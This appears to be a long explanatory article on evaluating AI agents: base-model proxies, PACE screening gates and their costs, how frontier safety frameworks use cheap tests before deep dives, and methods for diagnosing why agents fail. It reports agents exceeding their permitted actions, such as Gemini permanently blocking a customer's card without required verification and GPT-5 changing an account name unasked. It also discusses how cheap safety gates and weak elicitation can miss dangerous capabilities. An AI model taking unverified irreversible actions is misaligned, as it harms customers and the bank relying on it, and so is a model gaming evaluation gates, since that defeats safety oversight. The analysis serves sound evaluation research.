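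The history is also always correct, as in T-Eval, so APTBench can't measure recovery from mistakes. Some prompts reach about 128,000 tokens, which rules out checkpoints that can't yet handle inputs of that length.

Qin and colleagues report that APTBench scores correlate closely with agents' scores after post-training, and predict them better than general benchmarks do. Their experiments include small, medium and large models, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Ranking candidates of the same size is harder and more useful to a developer.

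Contamination could also strengthen the correlation with SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of APTBench's questions use bugs from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of bug reports as SWE-bench Verified. A base model that had seen the fixes in training would do better on both tests without being better at programming. A developer can reduce this risk by applying the method to trajectories from its own unpublished tasks.

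### Token statistics over expert solutions

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to a correct solution. Patel and colleagues use this to forecast agent performance from a single pass over an expert's solution, without generating any text. At each token, they compare the expert's choice with the model's predictions. They might record whether the expert's token was the model's top prediction, where it ranked among the predictions, or how uncertain the model was.

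They then average these results over the solution, giving some tokens more weight than others:

proxy = Σ (weight × result) / Σ weight

In this invented example, the expert writes "so the discriminant is negative". A result of 1 means the expert's token was the model's first guess. Rare words have larger weights.

| Token | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
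| discriminant | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| is | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unweighted average | | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 85% |

Both models correctly predict three of the five tokens, but B predicts the ones that contain the mathematics. Most of the loss over a long text comes from ordinary words, so a difference like this can easily go unnoticed in the total.

Patel and colleagues combined ten kinds of result with eight weighting schemes to get 80 proxies. They tested these on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Three strong open-weight models wrote the "expert" solutions, and the team deliberately left in some that had wrong answers. The team then used a simple learning method to find the combination of proxies that best ranked a sample of the models on four benchmarks,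 and used that combination to rank all 18 models on the other two.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Combination of all 80 proxies | 0.81 |
| Combination of three proxies | 0.78 |
| Best single proxy | 0.54 |
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, a weighted loss on expert solutions | 0.33 |

A rank correlation of 0.81 means ordering roughly four in five pairs of models correctly, compared with about three in five for 0.36. rBridge also uses expert solutions but does poorly, so switching to a more relevant text evidently isn't enough, and most of the gain comes from combining several statistics.

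The comparison with loss is weaker evidence against Pachocki than it appears. His figures are for base models, whereas all 18 models had been through post-training, which changes how a model predicts ordinary web text. The 0.81 correlation also comes from ranking finished reasoning models, so it isn't a forecast from base models. None of the six benchmarks involves an agent using tools. Each fit of the combination used about 11 of the 18 models, so the correlation might be lower for an entirely new set.

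Two other experiments are closer to the problem a developer faces. In one, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. Their proxies ranked the collections as well as direct testing did, using about a ten-thousandth of the computation. In the other, they used earlier points in a model's training to forecast its accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation. Their error was roughly half that of existing methods.

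Evaluators could extend the method to agents by using a successful trajectory as the expert solution. For the bank's refund tasks, the statistics should cover only the agent's messages and tool calls, since predicting what a customer will say is a different skill.

### Comparing checkpoints and comparing agents

A base-model score is most reliable for choosing between checkpoints of one recipe, or between pretraining datasets whose models will receive the same post-training, because the candidates then differ only in what the score measures. Du and colleagues' experiment supports using loss this way, and Patel and colleagues' two forecasting experiments support using token statistics. Both teams predicted scores on questions, though, so developers building agents should post-train a few checkpoints identically and check that the resulting agents rank in the predicted order.

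Loss comparisons can mislead even within one recipe. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, towards the end of training, and this lowers the loss. An earlier checkpoint can look worse than a later one just because it came before this reduction. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists the learning-rate schedule among the ways to shift loss without weakening the finished model, so developers should compare checkpoints from the same point in the schedule. When comparing text collections, they should measure loss on several kinds of text, since a model trained on more code will do better on code.

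The best base model for light post-training may not be the best for heavy reinforcement learning, so the trial post-training should resemble the real one as closely as the budget allows.

A buyer can't use a base-model score to choose between finished agents from different developers, because what each developer does after pretraining also affects performance. A bank that chose GPT-4.5 over o3 for its lower loss would have picked the model with the lower index score. The bank also can't measure the base models behind closed products, and the losses that companies publish aren't comparable. It should leave pretraining loss to the developers and compare the agents on its own refund and lost-card requests.

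## Deciding which models go on to the costly tests

If the bank has twenty candidate models and a whole-task test costs over a thousand dollars per model, it will want to drop the weakest ones first. It can do this with a gate, a rule that a model has to reach a set score on a cheap test before the evaluator runs the expensive one.

A gate can lead the evaluator to pay for a full test of a model that then fails, or to drop a model that would have succeeded. The evaluator finds out about the first mistake but usually not the second, because nobody runs the test that would have revealed it. Raising the pass mark reduces the number of wasted tests but increases the number of wrongly dropped models.

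### How PACE forecasts an agent's score

PACE, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, is a method for building the cheap test. They used it to predict scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with screenshots) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a reported bug). PACE takes its questions unchanged from 19 existing benchmarks, including IFEval, PlanBench and BFCL, whereas APTBench turns agents' trajectories into new questions.

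The team had scores for 14 models on 44,238 cheap items and on all four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they built a proxy of 100 items:

1. They rated each item's relevance, which is the rank correlation between the models' scores on that item and their scores on the agent benchmark. They ignored the sign, so an item that good agents tend to fail counts as much as one they tend to pass.
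2. They rated each item's leverage, which measures how much it contributes to the main patterns of difference between the models across all the items.
3. They chose some of the 100 items by relevance alone and the rest by relevance multiplied by leverage.
4. They fitted a regression to each group of items and took a weighted average of the two predictions.

In its simplest form, the regression is a weighted sum of the model's item scores:

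predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C

To predict which of two models is better, they fitted a similar formula to the differences between the models' item scores.

With 100 weights and only 14 models, a formula can easily fit the known scores perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. The team therefore left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. Lasso, a standard method, had an average error of 0.5 percentage points and a rank correlation of 0.99 on the models used to fit it, but an error of 5.7 points and a correlation of 0.46 on the left-out models.

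PACE did much better on left-out models:

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

### Whether an error of 3.8 points is small

The predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error in the table but rank the models least accurately. This can happen because the models' scores are so close together that almost any guess at a score will be nearly right.

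*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists scores for eight of the 14 models, all run in one harness. The scores range from 70.8% to 76.8%. Ignoring the cheap tests and guessing that each model would match the average of the other seven would give an error of 2.3 points, compared with PACE's 2.1. The comparison is rough, because PACE's scores come from a different harness and the scores of its other six models may be more spread out. But the Lasso results also suggest that predictions can have a small error without ranking the models well. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the real scores, yet their average error was 2.8 points.

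PACE's target scores come from a leaderboard by OpenHands, which also found only a small gap on bug fixing between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals. The models differ more on other work. In a June 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, six of PACE's models average between 49% and 67% across five kinds of task. Michelini and Neubig, in *The OpenHands Index*, call Claude the runaway winner in software testing, which the leaderboard measures with SWT-Bench. PACE orders 90% of model pairs correctly on that benchmark, probably in part because the models really do differ in software testing.

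PACE's average error of 3.8 points across the four benchmarks is an achievement. One version of Lasso had an average rank correlation of zero and an average error of 7.5 points, about twice PACE's.

With only 14 models, the 95% range for a rank correlation of 0.67 is wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation. The result also depends heavily on resampling. To stop the weights from fitting noise, the team redrew each benchmark's tasks at random 300 times and fitted the formula to all the resulting scores. Without this step, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.67 to 0.39.

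The left-out models were also fairly familiar, since 11 of the 14 have a relative from the same developer in the set. When Claude Opus 4.6 is left out, for example, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 remain. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a harder and more useful test. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 and recommend refreshing the set periodically. The set already needs refreshing, since its newest models date from early 2026.

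All the agent scores come from the OpenHands harness, so the forecasts may not hold in another one. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) includes the harness as an input when predicting whether a model will solve a coding task. It also uses the task's problem description, code, tests and reference solution. Evaluators could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to run, as well as which models to test.

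A forecast also shares the faults of the score it predicts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark as flawed, and OpenAI found in an audit that many of its tasks reject working solutions, so even a perfect forecast of the score would predict bug-fixing ability only moderately well.

### Good predictors that aren't prerequisites

The proxy for SWE-bench Verified has 65 image items, although the task contains only text. Of these items, 34 are questions about screenshots of web pages and 29 are visual puzzles. SWE-bench Multimodal has screenshots in its bug reports, but its proxy has only 25 image items.

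Song and colleagues treat the chosen items as evidence of which abilities each agent task demands. These numbers are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The selection method favors items that rank the 14 models in roughly the right order, whatever the reason.

One possible reason is that several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If that is why they failed the image items, the items may mostly separate models that accept images from models that don't. The models that accept images include the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which also happen to be strong at fixing bugs.

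This matters when an evaluator uses the proxy to decide which models to test further. A new text-only model that excelled at fixing bugs would fail most of the image items, and the evaluator would drop it for a weakness unrelated to fixing bugs. A developer could also train a model on visual puzzles and raise its forecast without improving its programming. Song and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game a public set of items, and suggest keeping the set private or changing it regularly.

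A gate that tests skills the task requires would be safer in this respect, because we could expect a model that fails the gate to fail the task too. But it might be useless for choosing between strong models, because they would all pass.

### What screening saves

Song and colleagues estimate that one full run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $63 on GAIA, $193 on SWE-bench Multimodal, $595 on SWE-bench Verified and $421 on SWT-Bench. Running all four costs $1,272 per model. The proxies cost less than 1% as much, or under $13 per model.

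Suppose an evaluator has 20 candidates at these prices:

| Plan | Screening | Full tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 in full | None | $25,438 | $25,438 |
| Screen 20, test the best 10 | Up to $254 | $12,719 | About $13,000 |
| Screen 20, test the best 5 | Up to $254 | $6,359 | About $6,600 |

Testing only five models saves almost $19,000, or 74%. Actual costs vary with the harness. A Princeton leaderboard lists $178 for a GAIA run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly three times the estimate above.

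Twenty candidates make 190 pairs. If PACE orders 84% of them correctly, it gets about 30 wrong, and at its accuracy for SWE-bench Verified it gets about 41 wrong. Most of these mistakes don't change which models go on to the full test. For example, swapping the second and third models has no effect if both go on, and neither does swapping the fifteenth and sixteenth. Only the 75 pairs with one model from the true top five and one from outside it can affect the selection.

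If the true and predicted scores follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.81, the best of the 20 candidates has roughly a 90% chance of being in the predicted top five. The evaluator can also expect to lose one or two of the true top five. With a correlation of 0.67, the best model's chance falls to a little under 80%. Sending ten models through instead of five costs another $6,400 and raises the best model's chance of being included to about 98% with the higher correlation and 94% with the lower.

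Screening out the best model often does little harm. The top four models in Willison's list are within 1.2 points of each other, so an evaluator who dropped the best one would probably still choose one almost as good.

A larger proxy seems worth the extra cost. With 500 items per benchmark instead of 100, PACE orders 89% of pairs correctly, which would reduce the mistakes from about 30 to 20, and screening would still be cheap. But results don't improve steadily as items are added. With only 25 items, the rank correlation was 0.83, slightly better than with 100, which is another sign that results from 14 models are noisy.

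These savings also assume that someone has already paid to build the gate, which requires scores from several models on both the agent benchmarks and the whole pool of cheap items. By the same price estimates, running the pool costs up to about $890 per model. Running both the benchmarks and the pool on 14 models would therefore cost around $30,000, more than testing the 20 candidates in full. This expense is avoidable for these four benchmarks because OpenHands publishes agent scores, and Song and colleagues plan to release their scores for the cheap items.

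Nobody has published scores for the bank's refund requests, so PACE would be worthwhile only if the bank expected to screen many batches of models. It could instead test every candidate on a random sample of 50 of its own tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points. That is precise enough to drop a model that scores 50%, but not to choose between models that score 80% and 84%, so both of those should go on to the full test.

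### Setting the pass mark

Where to set the pass mark depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of the full test, V the loss from overlooking a model that would have passed it, and p the chance that the model would pass. On average, the full test is worth running if

p × V > C, or p > C/V

If the bank's full test costs $1,000 per model and overlooking a suitable model would add $4,000 to its running costs, the bank should test any model with more than a 25% chance of passing. If overlooking one would add $40,000, the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

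The bank can turn this into a pass mark if it knows how far its forecasts tend to miss. PACE's forecasts on GAIA missed by 5.8 points on average. If the bank's errors are the same size and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7 points. A 25% cut-off then means dropping models whose predicted score is more than 5 points below the required one, and a 2.5% cut-off means dropping only those more than 14 points below. If the bank sets the pass mark at the required score itself, it will drop some models that have almost an even chance of succeeding.

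When the aim is to choose a model, V is usually modest and shrinks as you find more good candidates. A bank with three suitable models loses very little by missing a fourth, so it is reasonable to let only five of 20 candidates through.

A safety assessment is different because V is enormous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $1 million, and missing a dangerous capability has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to $100 billion in damage. The expected loss from missing the capability is then $100 million, so the assessment is worth running whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1%. These figures are invented, but with any plausible ones, a cheap test would have to show that the capability is very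 unlikely before it justified skipping the thorough assessment. A regression on 14 models can't establish a probability that low. It is also least reliable for a model more capable than all 14, which is the kind a safety team most needs to assess.

### Gates in safety frameworks

Frontier developers nevertheless use cheap tests in this way, because they release models too often to investigate each one in depth. OpenAI's framework has two tiers. OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. These are automated tests that approximate a dangerous capability, and each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. OpenAI then uses "deep dives" to gather stronger evidence, for example from expert attackers or laboratory studies.

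An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the automated test results. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The framework also rules out some deployments before the automated tests, since it covers only those with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Smaller models distilled from one judged below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

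Other companies have used similar rules. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put a preliminary assessment before a comprehensive one. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a model needed closer attention if it was four times as "performant" on automated tests, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has separate sections for the two assessments and is organised around Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, and in 2025 the company used early-warning tests with alert thresholds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives developers behind the frontier a template that starts with low-cost tests and a threshold for general capability.

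OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example of early results leading to further tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that preliminary evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. On that basis, OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused work that didn't meet the new requirements and arranged more tests.

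The deeper tests took about three and a half weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The perfect score on known flaws was a good reason to test further, but it couldn't show that Astra would find new ones.

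Caution of this kind delays work and uses computing power even when it turns out to be right. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of Astra's workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Had Astra proved less capable, much of this delay and extra computing would have resulted from a false alarm, which is still much easier to accept than a missed capability.

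The main objection to ruling out a danger with a cheap test is that a low score may reflect poor elicitation, which makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI tries to counter this by testing at the highest settings, with the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. This view is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows evaluators to stop investigating after a low score.

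The same problem arises when evaluators compare a new model with an older one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists such comparisons among the common kinds of assessment. An evaluator might skip the deeper tests if the new model scores no higher than one already judged safe, but whether that is justified depends on how well someone drew out the older model's abilities and whether the same prompts suit both models.

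Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, proposes that safety policies track "precursory capabilities", abilities that come before the dangerous ones. A low score on a precursor test is easier to interpret than a low score on a purely statistical proxy, provided that the danger depends on the precursor and the test draws it out properly. Both conditions need evidence. The first may fail, for example, when a model has a search tool and so may not need to know the chemistry that a precursor test asks about.

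An evaluator can check how often a gate misses something by running the full assessment on some models that scored below the threshold. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests. But even if full assessments of 20 such models find nothing dangerous, the miss rate could still be as high as 14% with 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Few developers release 20 frontier models in a year, and by the time a developer had released that many, the early results would describe models much weaker than its latest.

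## Finding out why an agent failed

Suppose the bank's chosen agent fails 30% of refund requests in the whole-task test. The score doesn't show what to fix. The agent may be unable to work out which fees the rules allow it to refund, in which case the bank needs a better model. Or it may answer every question about those rules correctly but, during a conversation, refund a fee before checking them. Changing the prompt or the harness might fix that, and a more knowledgeable model might not.

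### Comparing benchmark scores with behaviour

Guo and colleagues tried to measure the difference between having an ability and using it. They gave fifteen models from eight developers two sets of scores. One set has seven foundational scores, taken from tests that need no agent environment: MultiChallenge for understanding the task, MRCR for picking out information, MMLU-Pro for knowledge, LongBench v2 for combining information, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam for reasoning, IFBench for keeping to a required form, and the AUROC of a model's confidence for self-monitoring.

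The seven operation scores describe what each model did in simulated banking tasks. The banking domain comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The agent has to search 698 documents about products, rules and tools before it can act. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

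Guo and colleagues collected 1,451 trajectories, 96 or 97 per model. A language model annotated them without information about which model had produced each one or whether it had passed. It first listed the task's requirements, then rated how well the agent interpreted the goal, kept track of the situation, planned, chose actions, monitored its progress, recovered from errors and ended at the right point. Each of these seven operations received 1 if the agent fully met the requirements, 0.5 if it partly met them and 0 if it failed or skipped a required operation. Recovery was scored only if something had gone wrong first. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 100.

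The team then predicted each model's operation scores from its foundational scores, with a formula fitted to the other developers' models:

predicted score = b + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇

To keep the weights from fitting noise, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (actual − predicted)² + α × Σ β²

A larger α keeps the weights smaller. Leaving out a whole developer at a time makes this a stricter test than PACE's. Guo and colleagues define the capability realization gap as the observed score minus the predicted score.

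Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest gap. It came second of the fifteen on LongBench v2 and on judging its own answers, and the formula predicted an overall operation score of 68.5, the highest prediction for any model. It scored 54.8, so its gap is 54.8 − 68.5 = −13.7. Separate formulas for the seven operations give the same picture:

| Operation | Observed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | 63.1 | 78.6 | −15.5 |
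| Tracking the situation | 69.0 | 78.6 | −9.6 |
| Planning | 70.4 | 80.5 | −10.1 |
| Choosing actions | 39.7 | 52.7 | −13.0 |
| Monitoring progress | 60.4 | 77.4 | −17.0 |
| Recovering from errors | 40.7 | 57.0 | −16.3 |
| Ending at the right point | 31.8 | 46.2 | −14.4 |

Such an even shortfall doesn't point to one weak skill. GPT-5.5 appears to have a more specific weakness in recovery, where it scored 14.6 points below prediction despite an overall gap close to zero, but the recovery figure isn't reliable. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two sets and measured the gaps in each, the recovery gaps in one set had almost no correlation with those in the other (0.01). The overall gaps were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.80.

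The researchers also put three models in identical positions, with the same dialogue, database and tools, so that earlier turns couldn't explain any difference. In one position, a customer's card has been stolen. Gemini permanently blocked it without the required verification in all three attempts, and in all three further attempts with an added instruction to identify the applicable requirements before acting. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 never did. Across 18 tasks, Gemini repeated a violation in four, GLM-5.2 in two and Fable 5 in one. The researchers had already inspected some of these positions, so the counts don't estimate how often the models break rules in general.

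### How far to trust the gap

Guo and colleagues also used the two sets of scores to predict each model's average reward on the banking tasks. They measured success by the share of variation that the predictions account for:

Q² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average of the other developers' models)²

| Scores used in the prediction | Q² | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, just the average of the other developers' models | 0 | 8.5 |
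| Foundational | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| Operation | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| Both | 0.73 | 4.6 |

Foundational scores therefore explain about 38% of the variation in rewards between models. Operation scores explain much more, partly because they come from the same trajectories as the rewards. An agent that chose the right actions and stopped at the right point has usually completed the task, so its operation scores are nearly a second measure of the result. They can help explain a result, but the bank would have to run the tasks to get them.

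The predictions behind the gaps are less reliable. Guo and colleagues chose α = 10 after trying several values on the same fifteen models. When they chose α separately for each training set, the average error in predicting the overall operation score rose from 4.5 points to 8.0, worse than the 5.9 from guessing the average of the other developers' models. The small advantage of using both sets of scores to predict rewards also disappeared, with an error of 6.1 points compared with 4.8 for operation scores alone. Even with α = 10, the predicted order of the models barely matched the observed order (a rank correlation of 0.17).

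Gemini still does poorly after accounting for this objection. The thirteen models from other developers averaged 64.9 for their operations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower, so less than 4 points of its gap depend on the formula. Most of the other gaps are under 6 points, and a different α could easily produce gaps that size.

The word "realization" also implies more than the data support. A negative gap means a model did worse than its seven benchmark scores suggested. It may have abilities it doesn't use, or it may lack an ability that none of the seven tests measures, such as writing tool calls. All the evidence also comes from one domain, so nobody knows whether Gemini would fall short in the same way at a phone company.

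### Reading the trajectory

The study's scores also depend on automatic annotation. Software accepted 1,439 of the annotations and an AI assistant settled the other 12. The study had no independent human annotations to compare them with.

Models are not very good at locating a decisive mistake. In its best results, *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, identified the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, though its wrong answers were usually close to the right step. Guo and colleagues' annotator has the easier task of judging whether the agent met each requirement, so its error rate may be lower.

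Human labels can be debatable too. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' tasks, a customer asks for the best graphics card under $900 and adds, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name on the account. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a failure of common sense, since she was only identifying herself. But an annotator could just as reasonably blame the wording of the task, because many employees would have read the sentence the same way.

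Evaluators can find some faults without such judgement. In their study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues used a fixed text search to look for harness faults in 184 raw trajectories. The bank can search its own trajectories for expired keys, timeouts and cut-off replies before anyone interprets the agent's decisions.

### Correcting one step and replaying the rest

If one bad step caused a failure, correcting it should let the agent succeed. Guo and colleagues tested this on 38 saved positions from 13 tasks. They changed one piece of text or one tool call, either repairing a mistake or introducing one, and let the agent continue. In 12 of the 17 groups of cases, the average reward didn't change. Correcting the name of a tool led to success once, but not when they repeated the run. Correcting a written plan had no effect, which is unsurprising because the agent's next tool call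 stayed the same.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, got much larger effects. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop and showed each one in full to 13 models. Each model could replace a single action at any step. The software then restored the state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times in all. As a control, it also replayed the original action five times:

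causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 had the best result, at 51.3 points, although the differences between the 13 models weren't statistically significant. One well-chosen action therefore rescued about half of the runs.

The difference from Guo and colleagues' result probably comes from the choice of cases. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, and they built the tasks so that one overlooked fact changes which action is right. Their diagnosing models could also pick the most useful step. In the banking tasks, several rules often interact, and an agent that gets past one mistake can easily make another.

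The control matters because agents often succeed on a second try. In one setting of *MASIF* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and repairing a step had no clear additional benefit. Without the control, the repair would have looked very effective. Even if a repair beats its control, the replaced step may not be the original mistake, since a good later action can make up for an earlier bad one.

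### Supplying what the agent might lack

Another method is to give the agent a correct version of one thing it would normally have to work out, then count how many fewer tasks it fails. Shi and colleagues did this with the bank's documents. With no documents, models completed about 2% of tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% when it searched for the documents itself, and 39.7% when it was given exactly the ones it needed.

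Finding the right documents therefore accounts for at most about 15 of the 75 percentage points that the model lost. The remaining failures come from mistakes in applying the rules, ordering the steps, dealing with the customer or calling the tools. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to request the higher limit first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them. Few failures came from the simulated customer, since annotators found that it made errors that could prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations.

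The same method can give the opposite answer about a different job. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, asked agents to find and fix bugs in 100 software projects without saying what was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, fixing 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs. On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers gave it various kinds of help:

| What GPT-5.6 Sol received | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
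| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
| File names and line numbers | 19.2% |
| File names and line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% |

Sol can evidently repair most of these bugs once it knows what is wrong. Even showing it the exact lines helps far less than describing the fault, so its main weakness is noticing that the software misbehaves. A developer who saw only the 4.7% might have tried to improve its programming instead. The 75.3% could be somewhat inflated, because the reports are public and may lead a model to reproduce a fix from its training data.

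Agents can also fail most tasks even when they are given correct plans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) scored planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano's own plans left out only 4.2% of the steps in human-checked plans, though they often split one step into several. Given the human-checked plans, GPT-5 nano still completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%.

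In the trajectories, a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the links it tried to open led nowhere. The harness was partly responsible, since 34% of the model's actions were invalid when it had to write out each one in full, compared with 2% when it picked from a list. Letting it revise its plan once after a failure raised its success rate, even though the revised plans looked less like the human ones. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether a plan will work. The models tested were small and cheap, and GPT-5 nano also did the grading, so the percentages don't apply to frontier agents.

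How much execution matters depends on the task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the agent first declares what type of plan it will follow, and a harness built for that type carries out the plan. Using these harnesses instead of a general-purpose one raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

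An evaluator can find the weak stage of a longer process by supplying the correct result of each stage in turn. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) does this for memory, where an agent has to write notes, find them again later and use them. Suppose the bank's agent answers 60% of questions about earlier conversations correctly. If a perfect search of its own notes raises this to 75%, poor searching accounts for 15 points of the lost accuracy. If complete and correct notes then raise it to 90%, poor note-taking accounts for another 15. The agent loses the last 10 points by misusing information it already has.

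Supplying perfect information can exaggerate a weakness when no agent could have obtained that information. In the simulated stock-keeping task in *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an agent has to work out from its sales that demand has changed, whereas a reference with perfect information would order the right amount on the first day. *STOCKTAKE* therefore compares the agent with a statistical method that also lacks the information hidden from the agent, so any remaining shortfall reflects how the agent used the information it had. In the bank example, the equivalent comparison is with an experienced employee who sees only the agent's screen.

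Help can also make an agent perform worse, as the extra workflow did in the phone-company tests by Barres and colleagues. A fair control is to give the agent irrelevant documents of the same length as the help.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Asking the agent about a decision directly can show whether it has an ability that it fails to use. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, did this with tools. They asked 18 models which tools each task needed, then let the models attempt the task and recorded which tools they called. Both results get an overlap score:

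overlap = tools on both lists / tools on either list

If a task needs a weather service and a calendar and the model calls only the weather service, the overlap is 1/2. On 310 tasks that couldn't be done without tools, the version of Qwen3 235B without reasoning scored 98.7 out of 100 when asked which tools it needed, but 57.3 when it acted. The reasoning version scored 97.7 when asked and 97.2 when it acted. The version without reasoning could identify the right tools but often didn't use them, so teaching it what the tools are for wouldn't help much. Making it name the tools before it acts might help.

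Unnecessary tool calls are usually harmless. On tasks that needed no tools, Qwen3-Max scored very poorly on tool choice but still got 96% of the answers right. Anyone investigating failures should therefore count missing calls separately from unnecessary ones.

Whether a tool is necessary also depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. If a model made even one mistake on a question, they counted a tool as necessary for that model. They then offered each model a calculator or a search tool. The models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator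 on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama 3.2 3B used it on only 25% of the ones it couldn't.

To find out where the choice went wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether the model needed a tool. In most of the mismatches in the two models they traced, the classifier was right but the model acted otherwise. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the classifier cut its mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

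The information needed for a better decision was therefore present inside the network. Calling it knowledge goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a classifier may simply detect how long and complicated a sum is. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the bank won't have if it buys a closed model. The bank can still use Li and colleagues' approach, which only requires asking the model a question.

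### Repeating the task in another language

If the bank's agent fails in Icelandic, the cause may be the language or the banking task itself. Running the same tasks in English, with the same database, rules and correct outcome, helps to show which. The bank should compare the results task by task, as it would for two models that answered the same questions.

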